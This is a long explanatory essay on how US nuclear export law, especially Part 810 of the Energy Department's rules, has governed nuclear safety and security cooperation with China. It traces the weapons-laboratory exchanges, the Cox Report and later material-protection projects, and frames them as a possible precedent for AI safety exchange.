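# US licensing of nuclear safety cooperation with China as a precedent for AI safety exchange

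## How US law controls nuclear know-how

Nuclear safety cooperation means sharing the knowledge that helps another country run its reactors and handle its nuclear materials without accidents. Such cooperation between the United States and China has always been awkward. A meltdown at a Chinese plant would hurt people in China first, but fallout and public fear of reactors both cross borders, so Americans have a reason to help. However, a reactor with fewer faults also runs for more of the year, and some of what American engineers know could help a navy or a weapons programme. This raises the question of whether a government can help a rival avoid accidents without also strengthening it, and whether a licence can allow one without the other.

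American officials have had to deal with both questions since the 1980s. Their answers now interest people outside the nuclear field because AI companies and institutes that might share safety information with Chinese counterparts face a similar problem. Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on legal details, starting with one provision of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the basic US law on civil and military nuclear activity.

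### A ban with two exceptions

Section 57b of the Act makes it unlawful for anyone to take part, "directly or indirectly", in developing or making special nuclear material abroad. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium with more than the natural 0.711 percent of the isotope uranium-235. This definition covers most ordinary reactor fuel as well as bomb material.

The ban has two exceptions. An activity may go ahead if a formal agreement for cooperation with the other country specifically authorizes it. Otherwise, under section 57b(2), the Secretary of Energy may authorize it after determining that it "will not be inimical to the interest of the United States". The State Department must agree, and the Secretary must first consult the Commerce and Defense Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. As of 2021 the Secretary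 could not delegate the decision, according to *Overview of 10 CFR Part 810 Program*, a briefing by an Energy Department policy adviser (Strangis, 2021).

Most of the law's reach comes from the word "indirectly". A utility runs a power station to make electricity, but some of the uranium in the core turns into plutonium, so anyone who helps run the reactor is indirectly helping to make plutonium. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, a 2013 proposal to revise its rules, kept power reactors under control for this reason. Companies had objected that spent fuel can't be used in a bomb until the plutonium is chemically separated, and that this step, called reprocessing, was already under stricter control. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, then asked the department to limit its control to technology especially designed for producing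 or processing special nuclear material. The final rule, *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), rejected this request too, because light-water reactors, the common commercial type, produce plutonium.

The department was right about the physics, but the companies also had a point, since advice on running a power station is far from help with building a bomb. The department partly accommodated them by limiting its control over reactors to the parts inside or attached to the reactor vessel, the equipment that sets the power level in the core, and whatever holds, touches or controls the primary coolant. This boundary is based on plutonium production rather than the danger of an accident. The Commerce Department controls steam turbines. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that backup diesel generators are also outside the rule, although the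 loss of backup power led to the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011.

Within that boundary, the law covers advice, training and documents as well as hardware. The regulation defines technology as "assistance or technical data". Assistance includes instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting, while technical data includes blueprints, manuals, algorithms and computer codes. The regulation covers technology for the "use" of a reactor, which includes operation, maintenance and repair. An American who explains to a foreign crew how to stop a coolant pump from leaking has therefore transferred controlled technology, even if the explanation was only spoken. The regulation also sets no minimum amount. Companies asked the department to exempt American content in a joint design if it fell below a set percentage, but the department refused, preferring to judge each case on its facts.

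Under Section 57b, the test is whether an activity would harm American interests ("harmful, adverse, or hostile", in the Department of Energy's 2026 gloss). An applicant who shows that a transfer would prevent accidents has not yet met that test. The law does not separate safety from strength, and doing so would be hard because a repair like the one to the leaking pump both prevents a spill and keeps the plant running. Congress left officials to weigh these effects and backed their decisions with penalties of ten years in prison for a wilful violation, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States or aid a foreign nation.

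### Agreements, equipment licences and Part 810

Newcomers tend to confuse three legal instruments here, partly because a large sale needs all of them.

A 123 agreement, named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, is a civil nuclear cooperation agreement between the US government and another government or group of governments. US law requires one before major nuclear exports. The agreement sets the terms of trade but does not itself transfer anything. The researcher Jessica Lovering and two co-authors once described the thinking behind such exports as an "elementary bargain" in which other countries got access to superior American technology and the United States demanded strict security standards and international safeguards in return. Lovering (2026) uses the phrase again in *A Short Half-Life for the "Gold Standard"*.

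The NRC licenses the goods under Part 110 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material*. Some Part 110 licences are standing permissions open to anyone who meets the conditions, such as the *General license for the export of nuclear reactor components*.

Part 810 of the same title is the Energy Department's regulation on unclassified know-how. The Secretary uses it to exercise the power in section 57b(2).

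For an American company to sell a reactor to a Chinese utility, the two governments need a 123 agreement in force. The company needs an NRC licence to ship the reactor components, and authorization under Part 810 to hand over the design documents and train the operators. An NRC or Commerce Department licence for a component sometimes includes the technology that goes with it, and Part 810 then does not apply. A company that only advises and sells no equipment, as is often the case in safety cooperation, deals mainly with Part 810.

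### General and specific authorization

Part 810 gives permission in two ways. The first, a general authorization, is written into the regulation itself and covers classes of activity that the Secretary has already found harmless. An American firm can give commercial reactor designs to a company in France, for example, without asking the department first. The firm must report to the department within 30 days of starting, and it must have the French company's agreement not to pass the technology on to places outside the general authorization without the department's written approval. But a few general authorizations, chiefly those for reactor safety, require the exporter to go to the department first.

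A specific authorization is the Secretary of Energy's approval of a single application. Exporting the same designs to a customer in India or China would require one. The Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) sets out the steps. The applicant describes the recipient, the facility, the technology and its approximate value. An officer at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the branch of the department that runs Part 810, gets a technical review from a national laboratory and drafts a recommendation. The other agencies should respond within 30 days. The State Department also asks the foreign government for written assurances that it will not use the technology for weapons, and the US government cannot control how quickly the reply comes. The file goes to the Secretary only after these steps are complete.

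Strangis counts ten factors that reviewers weigh. Two matter a good deal for safety work: how much the technology would add to what the recipient country can already do, and whether that country could get comparable help elsewhere. Staff also check whether the recipient has been involved in diverting sensitive technology.

Most activity never goes through this process. In fiscal year 2020, 568 of the 743 reports, applications and other actions that Strangis tallied were reports on generally authorized activities.

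### Foreign nationals, public information and sensitive technology

When an American employer gives controlled technology to a foreign national, the department treats it as an export to that person's country, even if the technology never leaves the United States. This is called a deemed export. For example, if a Chinese engineer on a work visa opens a file of reactor core data at a US design firm, the law treats the data as exported to China. The rule doesn't apply if the engineer has a green card, because the department treats permanent residents like citizens for this purpose.

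Employers argued that staff working in the United States could hardly be producing plutonium abroad, even indirectly. The department accepted this argument for one group. Since 2015, a general authorization has covered foreign nationals who work for a US employer, sign a confidentiality agreement and have unescorted access to an NRC-licensed facility. Such access requires a psychological interview, drug testing and an employment history check. Companies wanted the same treatment for people cleared only to see protected security information. The department considered the NRC's screening of these people insufficient because it required just a criminal record check.

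Part 810 does not cover public information, whoever receives it. An American company may give a seminar to Chinese engineers if it draws only on documents that anyone can get from the NRC's databases. But according to the department's FAQ, an expert's interpretation of public documents may be controlled if the interpretation is not itself public. This limits safety work, because the other side usually wants the expert's reading of the documents. Published results of fundamental research are also exempt. University research qualifies as fundamental research if the university is free to publish it, but not if a corporate sponsor can first remove what it wants to keep as trade secrets.

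No general authorization covers sensitive nuclear technology, as CustomsMobile's copy of *Activities requiring specific authorization* shows. The term means non-public information that is important to enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel or producing heavy water, a form of water that some reactors use and that can help a country make plutonium from natural uranium. For example, an exporter needs the Secretary's specific approval to send an enrichment plant's operating manual to Japan, just as it would to send the manual to China. Nobody can transfer classified information under Part 810.

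### Why China is not on the list

For know-how that falls between public information and sensitive technology, the destination usually determines whether a transfer is generally authorized. Appendix A to Part 810 lists the destinations that qualify. The Department of Energy counted 51 in June 2026, after adding Thailand. The Philippines and Singapore had joined the previous December, as the NNSA announced in *Energy Department expands list of Part 810 "generally authorized destinations"* (2025). One entry is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. China does not appear in CustomsMobile's copy of the list, *Generally Authorized Destinations*.

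China and Russia both have 123 agreements with the United States, but neither is on the Part 810 list of generally authorized destinations. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 'Generally Authorized' Destination List* that a country generally needs a 123 agreement to be listed, and the US government must have no other policy or security concerns about it. Chile is a partial exception, listed only for work under one particular IAEA arrangement. The Department of Energy also considers a country's record as a trading partner and its standing in nonproliferation treaties.

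In its 2013 proposal, the department said it had left China and Russia off the list because both are nuclear-weapon states and neither had been open enough about where its civilian nuclear programme ends and its military one begins. Several companies objected that China already had the bomb and knew how to make the material for it, so slow licensing would keep nothing from China and would only send the business to French or Russian vendors. They were probably right about warheads, but reactors have other military uses. A 2015 law requires the Secretary to identify civil technologies that need protection from diversion into a foreign military programme, and names naval propulsion alongside weapons. It also gives the intelligence agencies a chance to comment before the Secretary decides on a covered transfer. The Secretary must notify Congress 14 days before authorizing the transfer of a protected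 technology, though that deadline can be waived if there is an imminent radiological hazard.

The department's 2015 rule kept China off the list, so most transfers of reactor know-how to China start with an application. Such transfers were never banned, and by 2013 the department had granted numerous authorizations for both China and Russia. It expected to grant more, "based upon consideration of the specific facts of each proposed transaction". Since 2018, officials have reviewed applications with a presumption for or against approval, depending on the technology and the recipient.

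### Safety, security and safeguards

American nuclear work with China has had several aims with confusingly similar names. Safety means preventing accidents, such as a runaway chain reaction, a release of radioactivity or a worker's overexposure to radiation. Security means preventing theft and sabotage with guards, locks, alarms and background checks. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that let outsiders detect a government diverting nuclear material to weapons.

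In Part 810's special provision for "operational safety", the term covers only accidents, so it excludes help with fences and alarms. Safeguards appear in Part 810 mainly as a condition, since Americans can use the general authorization for safety help only for foreign reactors under IAEA safeguards. China can meet that condition on easier terms than most countries because, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, it has a voluntary-offer agreement with the IAEA that covers only the civilian facilities it chooses to put forward. Inspectors can confirm that material at those sites stays there, but they cannot track what China's military does with an idea it got from a civilian engineer.

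Helping with safety and helping with security also carry different risks. Safety advice may reveal how to get more out of a reactor, while a security specialist who explains how to protect a plutonium store has to discuss how someone might break into it. Material accounting belongs partly to security and partly to safeguards, because an exact inventory will reveal both theft by an employee and cheating by a government.

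## Weapons-laboratory exchanges with China, 1980–1999

Nuclear weapons have dangers that power stations don't: someone could fire one without orders, or a crash could set off the explosive inside it. Americans cannot use Part 810 to help another country with these problems, because much of how a warhead works is classified. When Chinese weapons scientists asked for such help in the 1980s and 1990s, senior officials in Washington had to decide what to allow. They refused help with the weapons themselves but approved a narrower programme, which lasted less than five years.

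### The request for coded locks

Contact between the US and Chinese nuclear weapons programmes grew out of ordinary physics. In July 1978 a Chinese scientific delegation visited Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The delegation included Yang Fujia, a Shanghai physicist who had been in the same Copenhagen research group as a Los Alamos scientist in the 1960s. Yang also had close ties to China's weapons programme, though few people even in China knew it. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in many of the events, credits Yang with arranging much of what came next.

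Yang invited Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos who by then ran the company General Atomics. Agnew agreed to come if he could see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, and went there in 1982 as a private citizen. He walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples, which he gave to Los Alamos to analyse. His hosts asked many questions about American weapons, and Agnew said he told them very little. They also wanted help with permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Agnew took the request back to Washington.

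Energy Department officials turned it down, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought this very short-sighted, and the legal argument looks weak. The treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from helping non-nuclear-weapon states make nuclear weapons, but China counts as a nuclear-weapon state because it tested a bomb before 1967. The treaty also bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, but a lock for China's own weapons would have transferred neither.

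Secrecy was a better reason to refuse. A PAL works on the parts of a warhead that arm and fire it, so it is hard to explain how to build a good one without discussing how warheads work. Reliable locks also let a country give its weapons to more units and keep them readier to fire. We can't rule out that the officials had these risks in mind, because the story rests on what Agnew remembered more than 20 years later in *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (Palevsky, 2005). Agnew also talked there about Chinese interest in the Mark-12A, which carries an American warhead back through the atmosphere, so his hosts were curious about more than locks.

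The Americans were curious too. In June 1990 John Hopkins, who led the Los Alamos weapons programme, visited Lop Nur with four others. Three of the four worked in intelligence, and one of them, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, was the Energy Department's head of intelligence. Hecker says the Chinese knew that only Hopkins and his wife, a plutonium chemist, were really weapons scientists, but let the whole party in. In a short history of the two countries' nuclear relations for *The Foreign Service Journal*, Yanliang Pan notes that what American visitors learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons.

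By 1994, it seemed to Hecker and his colleagues that China relied on strict handling rules rather than safe design to prevent nuclear weapon accidents. Its warheads did not appear to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation of the explosive at a single point would not cause a significant nuclear blast. They also did not seem to use the less sensitive explosives that can survive a fire or a fall. Chinese scientists asked again in the 1990s about the locks known as PALs and made broader overtures about weapon safety and security, but the United States still did not supply the locks. Hecker's team suspected that Russia might already have helped with them, in which case the American refusal had not kept the technology from China.

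### What the State Department approved in 1994

After the Soviet Union collapsed, scientists from the American laboratories began working directly with Russian scientists to keep Russian nuclear material from being lost or stolen. Hecker wanted to do the same in China, where he feared similar turmoil. On a first visit in March 1994, he found safety and security lax or absent at a Beijing nuclear institute. He wrote a proposal for Charles Curtis, the Under Secretary of Energy, who supported it.

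In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, wrote to the Energy Department asking it to set up contacts between American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists. According to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), the letter allowed work that was to start with arms control and nonproliferation, and officials could add other topics, such as environmental problems, case by case. Nancy Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories along with Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons.

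Hecker took four colleagues to the academy's headquarters in Mianyang that October. His hosts told him that they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety before a test ban came into force, but did not tell him that they were carrying out one that same week. According to a 2025 history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, that test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads that would later let China put several on one missile. The hosts' explanation was partly true, because China did test a less sensitive explosive, though not until July 1996. The same series of tests made Chinese warheads safer, smaller and lighter, which shows how hard it can be to make a weapon safer without also making it more capable.

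After the trip, Hecker recommended working together on basic science, converting military work to civilian uses, controlling nuclear material, and weapon safety. The Chinese were particularly interested in weapon safety, but the State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards. Officials worried about spying and about Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

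The State Department chaired a group that oversaw the programme and included the Energy and Defense Departments, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and two White House offices. In 1995 the group approved four topics: protecting and accounting for nuclear material, monitoring nuclear sites, atmospheric science related to nonproliferation, and technical problems in verifying compliance with a test ban. It later added export controls. The State Department did not want the contacts to undercut American sanctions on China or give the public the impression that the United States was supporting Chinese nuclear weapons.

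*The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford University critique of the congressional inquiry that later ended the programme, describes the other precautions. Counterintelligence staff at the laboratories checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, and briefed American travellers before each trip and questioned them afterwards. Delegations to China moved as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if some members knew Chinese. The US embassy in Beijing had to approve every visit. At the American laboratories, Chinese guests stayed out of the classified areas, except for occasional courtesy calls at the director's office. These precautions applied to a programme that, at its peak, paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each laboratory. Each country covered its own costs, so no American money went to China.

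The system was stricter than a Part 810 authorization in some ways, because officials approved the subjects in advance and then supervised the conversations. Hecker found it stifling. Yang had advised him to deal with the academy as a scientist and leave official business to governments, with "no mixing". The academy's director could approve foreign scientific visits himself, but needed higher permission if foreign officials were involved. By putting so many officials in charge, Washington lost some of the easy contact that had got Hecker into Mianyang. Still, Congress probably would not have tolerated anything looser between weapons laboratories.

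### The Beijing demonstration

Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. One project compared ways of tracing material released into the atmosphere back to its source. In August 1997 American scientists ran a workshop in Beijing on how weapons experts help a government decide which exports to control. Prindle reports that 18 people from the academy traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend, the same week China issued new rules on nuclear exports.

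The Chinese also turned down some proposals. In 1996 the Americans suggested sharing recordings of mining blasts in both countries, so that nobody would mistake a blast for a nuclear test. The academy replied that this was outside its work. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the data might help outsiders work out how powerful past tests had been. American officials feared that their own side might accidentally disclose information in the same way.

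The largest project was a demonstration of material protection, control and accounting, which means guarding nuclear material, controlling access to it and tracking how much there is. It took place over a week in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre near Beijing. The scientists set up a vault-like room containing real nuclear material. China provided the room, the material and the neutron counters used to measure it. The Americans provided security sensors, a computer to control entry and display alarms, and accounting software. The project aimed to show Chinese officials and nuclear managers how these pieces could work as one system, so that an alarm at the door and a shortfall in the accounts would both point to a theft.

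The demonstration showed that weapons scientists from the two countries could work together on a practical security problem without revealing secrets. It did not make any Chinese weapons site more secure, which was supposed to come later. By the end of 1998, the American scientists had found an opportunity to use one of the techniques at a Chinese fuel factory, but they had no time to do it.

### Hughes, Loral and the failed rockets

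The trouble arose from American companies' use of Chinese rockets to launch satellites. Chinese rockets were cheaper, and American ones were in short supply. Launches carrying American-built satellites failed in 1992, 1995 and 1996, and the satellites' manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped find out why.

Hughes built the satellites lost in 1992 and 1995. After the failures, its staff gave Chinese engineers information about how air had buffeted the fairing, the nose cone that protects a satellite during launch. China, which had supplied the fairing, denied that it was at fault but changed the design after the second failure.

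In the 1996 case, which involved a Loral satellite, Chinese engineers blamed the failure on the rocket's inertial measurement unit, which senses the rocket's motion, but their explanation did not fit some of the flight data. The insurer asked for an independent review, and a Loral employee chaired it at China's request. The reviewers suggested a different fault in the same unit, which the Chinese confirmed and fixed. Someone faxed the preliminary report to the Chinese participants before Loral had obtained US government approval. Loral itself later reported this mistake to the government.

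The State Department controls exports of military technology, including technical information and advice, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* reports that a special House committee found both firms had broken these regulations by sharing know-how without State Department licences. The firms already had licences connected with the launches, and the dispute was over whether they needed another to investigate an accident.

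Johnston and colleagues considered it unclear whether the companies needed a licence. Government policy was ambiguous at the time, and in 1996 responsibility for licensing commercial satellites moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department. According to Johnston and colleagues, officials who learned of the exchanges advised the companies to apply for a licence to find out. But both firms were eventually penalized. Loral paid $14 million in a January 2002 settlement, and Hughes paid $32 million, as Hecker recounts. Because the companies reached agreements with the State Department, no court decided whether they had needed a licence.

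It is also unclear how much the advice helped China's military. The House committee argued that it made Chinese rockets more reliable and could do the same for future missiles. Johnston and colleagues thought the specific repairs were unlikely to help missiles, because ballistic missiles don't generally need the elaborate fairing that protects a satellite, and a mobile missile operates under different conditions from a space rocket. They were more concerned that the Chinese could have learned, by watching Western engineers, how to investigate a failure rigorously and report the result even if it was embarrassing. That skill could help with any rocket, and a ban on sharing specific technical details would not stop anyone from learning it.

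Congress tightened the rules before the cases were settled. A defence law enacted in October 1998 returned export licensing for commercial satellites to the State Department, effective in 1999. The department then struggled to process applications predictably, and some foreign customers stopped wanting American satellites. Universities that built research satellites had to register as munitions contractors. In June 1999 the House voted 428 to 0 for an amendment requiring regular reports on the licensing change and on technology transfers to China, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group.

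### The Cox Report and the end of the exchanges

Christopher Cox, a California Republican, chaired the House committee, which had five Republican and four Democratic members. It began with the satellite cases in mid-1998 and took up the nuclear laboratories that October. In 1995, a Chinese informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan with a document that included details of the W-88, a warhead carried on American submarines. Some officials suspected that the details came from a weapons laboratory.

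The Cox committee adopted its report unanimously on 30 December 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a declassified version appeared in May 1999. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. It also attacked the laboratory exchanges, writing that visits and conferences let Chinese scientists meet American weapons designers outside official sessions and pick out people to target. In *The Cox Report and the US*, Marco Di Capua (1999) quotes these passages and objects that they leave out all the precautions. He handled Chinese affairs at Livermore, so he was defending his own laboratory's work, but he was right that the committee had not examined how the laboratory managed the risk.

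The committee reasonably complained that the government had never properly compared the risks of the exchanges with their benefits. According to a summary by the Acronym Institute, the committee asked five agencies to have their inspectors general examine the risks. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky replied in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had not weighed the risks against the benefits either.

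A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence agencies' assessment of the damage. According to Hecker's summary, the panel found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up some of its work by showing which lines of research to follow. The panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American warheads. It had not yet seen any effect on China's deployed weapons. It also recommended a separate study of the laboratory contacts and noted their possible value for safety, command and control, and nonproliferation.

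The Stanford critics went further, arguing that the committee had given readers no way to tell how much China had stolen, how much it had found in public sources and how much it had worked out for itself. They also caught some careless errors, such as the committee's statement that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three types. They conceded, however, that the best evidence might still be classified. John Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, criticized the report on the day of its release, according to Arms Control Today's *The Cox Report*. China denied stealing any nuclear secrets and, according to the Arms Control Association, argued that plenty of information on American weapons was publicly available.

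On the published evidence, the committee was right that espionage had happened but did not show that the exchanges had caused it. The Jeremiah panel could not say how much of China's progress came from espionage and how much from conferences, publications, press leaks or its own research. The CIA received the document about the W-88 in 1995, before the joint workshops had started, although Chinese scientists had already been visiting the laboratories for years.

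These distinctions made little difference in 1999. In March the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying for China but had him held in solitary confinement for copying restricted files to an insecure computer. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologized for his treatment. Hecker considers the espionage accusations unproven but believes that Lee committed serious security violations over many years.

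China stopped the programme. In February 1999 Chinese agencies told the American scientists that work on checking compliance with the test ban would have to wait for a better time. They postponed visits, pulled out of a meeting at one of the laboratories and cancelled further activities as the year went on. Congress and US government agencies also strongly discouraged contact.

In 2003 Linton Brooks, who headed the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, wrote to offer to resume the exchanges. General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in China's weapons programme, wanted the letter to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree only that it had been legal. Qian had personal reasons to insist. A Chinese colleague told Hecker that many people in China had believed the Cox Report, and that even friends and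 family of some of the country's most honoured weapons scientists had doubted that the scientists' achievements were their own. Civilian institutes on both sides later worked together on nuclear security, but the weapons laboratories did not resume their programme. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that Hui Zhang was still calling for exchanges to resume, beginning with less sensitive work.

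### Hecker's defence of the programme

Hecker still believes the exchanges were right. They gave Americans an unusually close view of China's weapons complex and started conversations about weapon safety and how to verify a test ban. After 1999 the United States lost most of that view, but China still built modern laboratories and kept working with Russia. Hecker's review of Russian publications suggests that Chinese and Russian weapons institutes began cooperating in 1992 and were still doing so in 2020. They worked mainly on the science behind weapons rather than on safety and security. If this is correct, China lost the partner most concerned with safeguards when the American exchanges ended.

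The benefit to Chinese nuclear security is harder to judge. Hecker is confident that American help made nuclear material safer throughout China, because the weapons academy could learn from the civilian institute. But he admits that nobody is sure how much the military side adopted, because direct contact had ended. He saw conditions at the civilian institute improve greatly over some 40 visits. No outsider has reported a similar record for the weapons sites.

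Hecker's account also contains a good argument against his own position. He thinks that Chinese scientists were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked computer models against the results. Such methods can remain useful after particular secrets are out of date. The academy later rebuilt itself as a science-based laboratory system much like the American one and opened a graduate school. Hecker gives most of the credit to China's own efforts and to scientists who came home from Western universities. Still, if China mainly wanted to see how the Americans worked, the precautions of the 1990s were protecting the wrong thing, because counterintelligence officers who keep visitors away from classified files can hardly stop them from noticing how a good laboratory is run.

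Opponents of the exchanges could accept nearly all of Hecker's facts and still conclude that the United States had helped a rival build better weapons. Hecker would reply that China would have built them anyway, and that the exchanges at least let Americans see inside its weapons programme. The answer depends largely on how far China could have gone alone, which no one can measure. The small official programme of 1995 to 1999 probably made little difference either way, because it dealt with vaults, alarms and export rules and paid for so few people. The earlier visits and the many Chinese students at American universities probably mattered more.

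### Why Moscow learned about PALs and Beijing did not

The United States had been more forthcoming with the Soviet Union, its main enemy. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration told the Soviets about PALs, partly through a public speech by John McNaughton, a Defense Department official, in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tried to explain the difference by comparing American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology in four cases: the Soviet Union from 1961 to 1963, China from 1990 to 1999, Pakistan from 1998 to 2003 and Russia from 1994 to 2007. The evidence comes from archives and 20 interviews.

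Ding argues that how a country can share safety technology depends on how complex the technology is. The first PALs were fairly simple, so a government could pass on the main idea by describing it. Later ones were much more intricate, and helping another country with them requires engineers to pass on tacit knowledge, or skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. The engineers have to spend time together, and each side has to trust the other. The supplier worries about giving away secrets of its own weapons, while the recipient worries that a foreign lock might contain a hidden way to disable its arsenal. Regular contact between scientists can build both the knowledge and the trust.

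Closer contact between weapons laboratories has generally accompanied help with more complex technology. The Soviet Union learned about a simple device with hardly any contact between weapons scientists. Russia received help with more complex technology during years of close work between Russian and American laboratories. China and Pakistan had no comparable relationship with the American laboratories, and the United States did not give either of them permissive action links (PALs).

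The most obvious alternative explanation is the political risk of helping a rival. It fits 1999 well, when any contact with Chinese weapons scientists had become a scandal, but it fits the earlier cases poorly. Kennedy's officials shared the idea with Moscow at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, and the Energy Department turned China down in 1982, when Washington and Beijing were cooperating against the Soviet Union.

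Proliferation risk explains some of the caution towards China, because officials in 1994 were worried about its dealings with Pakistan and North Korea. But they also worried that Russian material and expertise might end up abroad, and they treated that danger as a reason to help Russia. Legal limits are most convincing as an explanation in the case of Pakistan, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize as a nuclear-weapon state. The treaty gives Russia and China the same status, so it can't explain why Russia got more help than China. It also did not yet exist when Kennedy's officials spoke about permissive action links (PALs).

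Ding's explanation therefore does better than any of these alone, but the Chinese case does not fit it well. By the end of 1994, American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other for well over a decade, and the Chinese had shown Hecker's group more of their programme than any Americans had seen before. The contact failed to develop because the State Department restricted it, largely out of fear of spying and proliferation. A lack of trust between scientists may therefore have been a result of the decision not to share weapon-safety technology, as well as a cause of it.

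The Russian case has a similar problem. Russia had close laboratory contacts, but it also had a collapsing economy and a huge, poorly guarded stock of nuclear material, and it received far more American money. With only four cases, it is hard to tell which of these explains the different outcome. Ding's theory is more persuasive about what it takes to transfer a complex technology once two governments want to do it than about why they want to.

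Hecker and his colleagues had hoped for a process like the one Ding describes, in which successful work on vaults and export rules would build enough trust to move on to the safety of the weapons. The laboratories had more than ten years to develop that kind of relationship in Russia, but had about two years of joint projects in China before the visits stopped.

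## Nuclear security projects and reactor safety work with China, 2000–2016

The 1999 break ended contact between the weapons laboratories, but the two countries' reactor regulators kept working together, and an NRC commissioner visited China in spring 2001. From 2004 the Energy Department and Chinese civilian institutes ran joint projects on guarding nuclear material. Most of this work took place under agreements between governments and seems to have needed no commercial licence. The main exception was the sale of four Westinghouse reactors. The sale probably transferred more safety knowledge to China than the official projects did, because the safety features were part of the design.

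### The letter that Washington would not write

In January 2004 Siegfried Hecker stopped in Beijing on his way home from North Korea and met Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons academy. Hu wanted to resume work with the American laboratories, especially to protect the 2008 Beijing Olympics from terrorists. But General Qian Shaojun was still waiting for a letter stating that the earlier exchanges had been legal and mutually beneficial.

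Linton Brooks, the Energy Department's nuclear security chief, tried several times in 2005 and 2006 to get the words "mutually beneficial" approved. According to Hecker, the attempts failed because the Cox Report had convinced Bush administration officials that the United States could not have gained anything. Republicans still respected Christopher Cox, who by then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brooks eventually told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it. Barack Obama said in 2008 that he supported resuming the exchanges, but his administration did not write the letter either.

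The phrase would not have committed the United States to anything, but it would have put an administration on record against a unanimous House committee in support of a programme that few voters had heard of except through a spy scandal.

Even with the right letter, the programme might have run into trouble, because the two sides wanted different things from it. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The academy mainly looked after China's warheads, and it wanted joint work in basic science. By August 2004 Hecker's team had a plan that set out the benefits, risks and precautions for each possible subject. Its examples of basic science included computer modelling and the way materials deform under sudden force. Scientists can study both without using anything secret, but both also help a country maintain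 warheads it can no longer test, so Congress would probably have objected.

The work therefore moved to the China Institute of Atomic Energy, the civilian centre that had hosted the 1998 demonstration, and to the China Atomic Energy Authority, the government agency that dealt with foreign partners. Weapons scientists had little involvement. The Chinese participants had instructions not to call any of it "lab-to-lab".

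### Government agreements instead of licences

The new projects came under a June 1998 agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear technology between the Energy Department and China's State Development Planning Commission. Its subjects included export control, material accounting, physical protection and technology for international safeguards, according to Pregenzer's *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (2011). A statement of intent in 2004 added the security of radioactive sources and tied the work to counterterrorism.

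Participants' accounts of the security projects cite these agreements and do not mention a Part 810 authorization. This is unsurprising because the Energy Department, which grants such authorizations, was itself the American partner, and security equipment such as storeroom alarms does not help anyone make plutonium. Other export controls still applied. Before the Olympics, the department offered China radiation detectors, but The Washington Times (2008) reported that the United States had not supplied any goods restricted for export to China under the US munitions list.

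### The 2005 demonstration

In October 2005 American and Chinese specialists spent a week at the institute near Beijing demonstrating how to protect, measure and track nuclear material. *Ten Years of Successful Bilateral Cooperation on Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Peterson, Therios and colleagues, 2015) describes the demonstration as the first focus of the governments' new collaboration. The two sides jointly evaluated the physical protection at two of the institute's facilities and built an outdoor field for testing sensors. The governments shared the project's $6 million cost, according to UPI's *U.S. Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005). The American contribution included $900,000 worth of equipment, some of which went back to the United States afterwards.

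Brooks told reporters that he knew of no earlier demonstration of this kind in China or anywhere else, although scientists from the two countries had held a similar one at the same institute seven years before. He also said that the United States had mostly given Russia assistance but wanted a partnership with China. A partnership was easier on Chinese pride and cost the United States less, but a partner that pays its own costs has less reason to let others check its later work.

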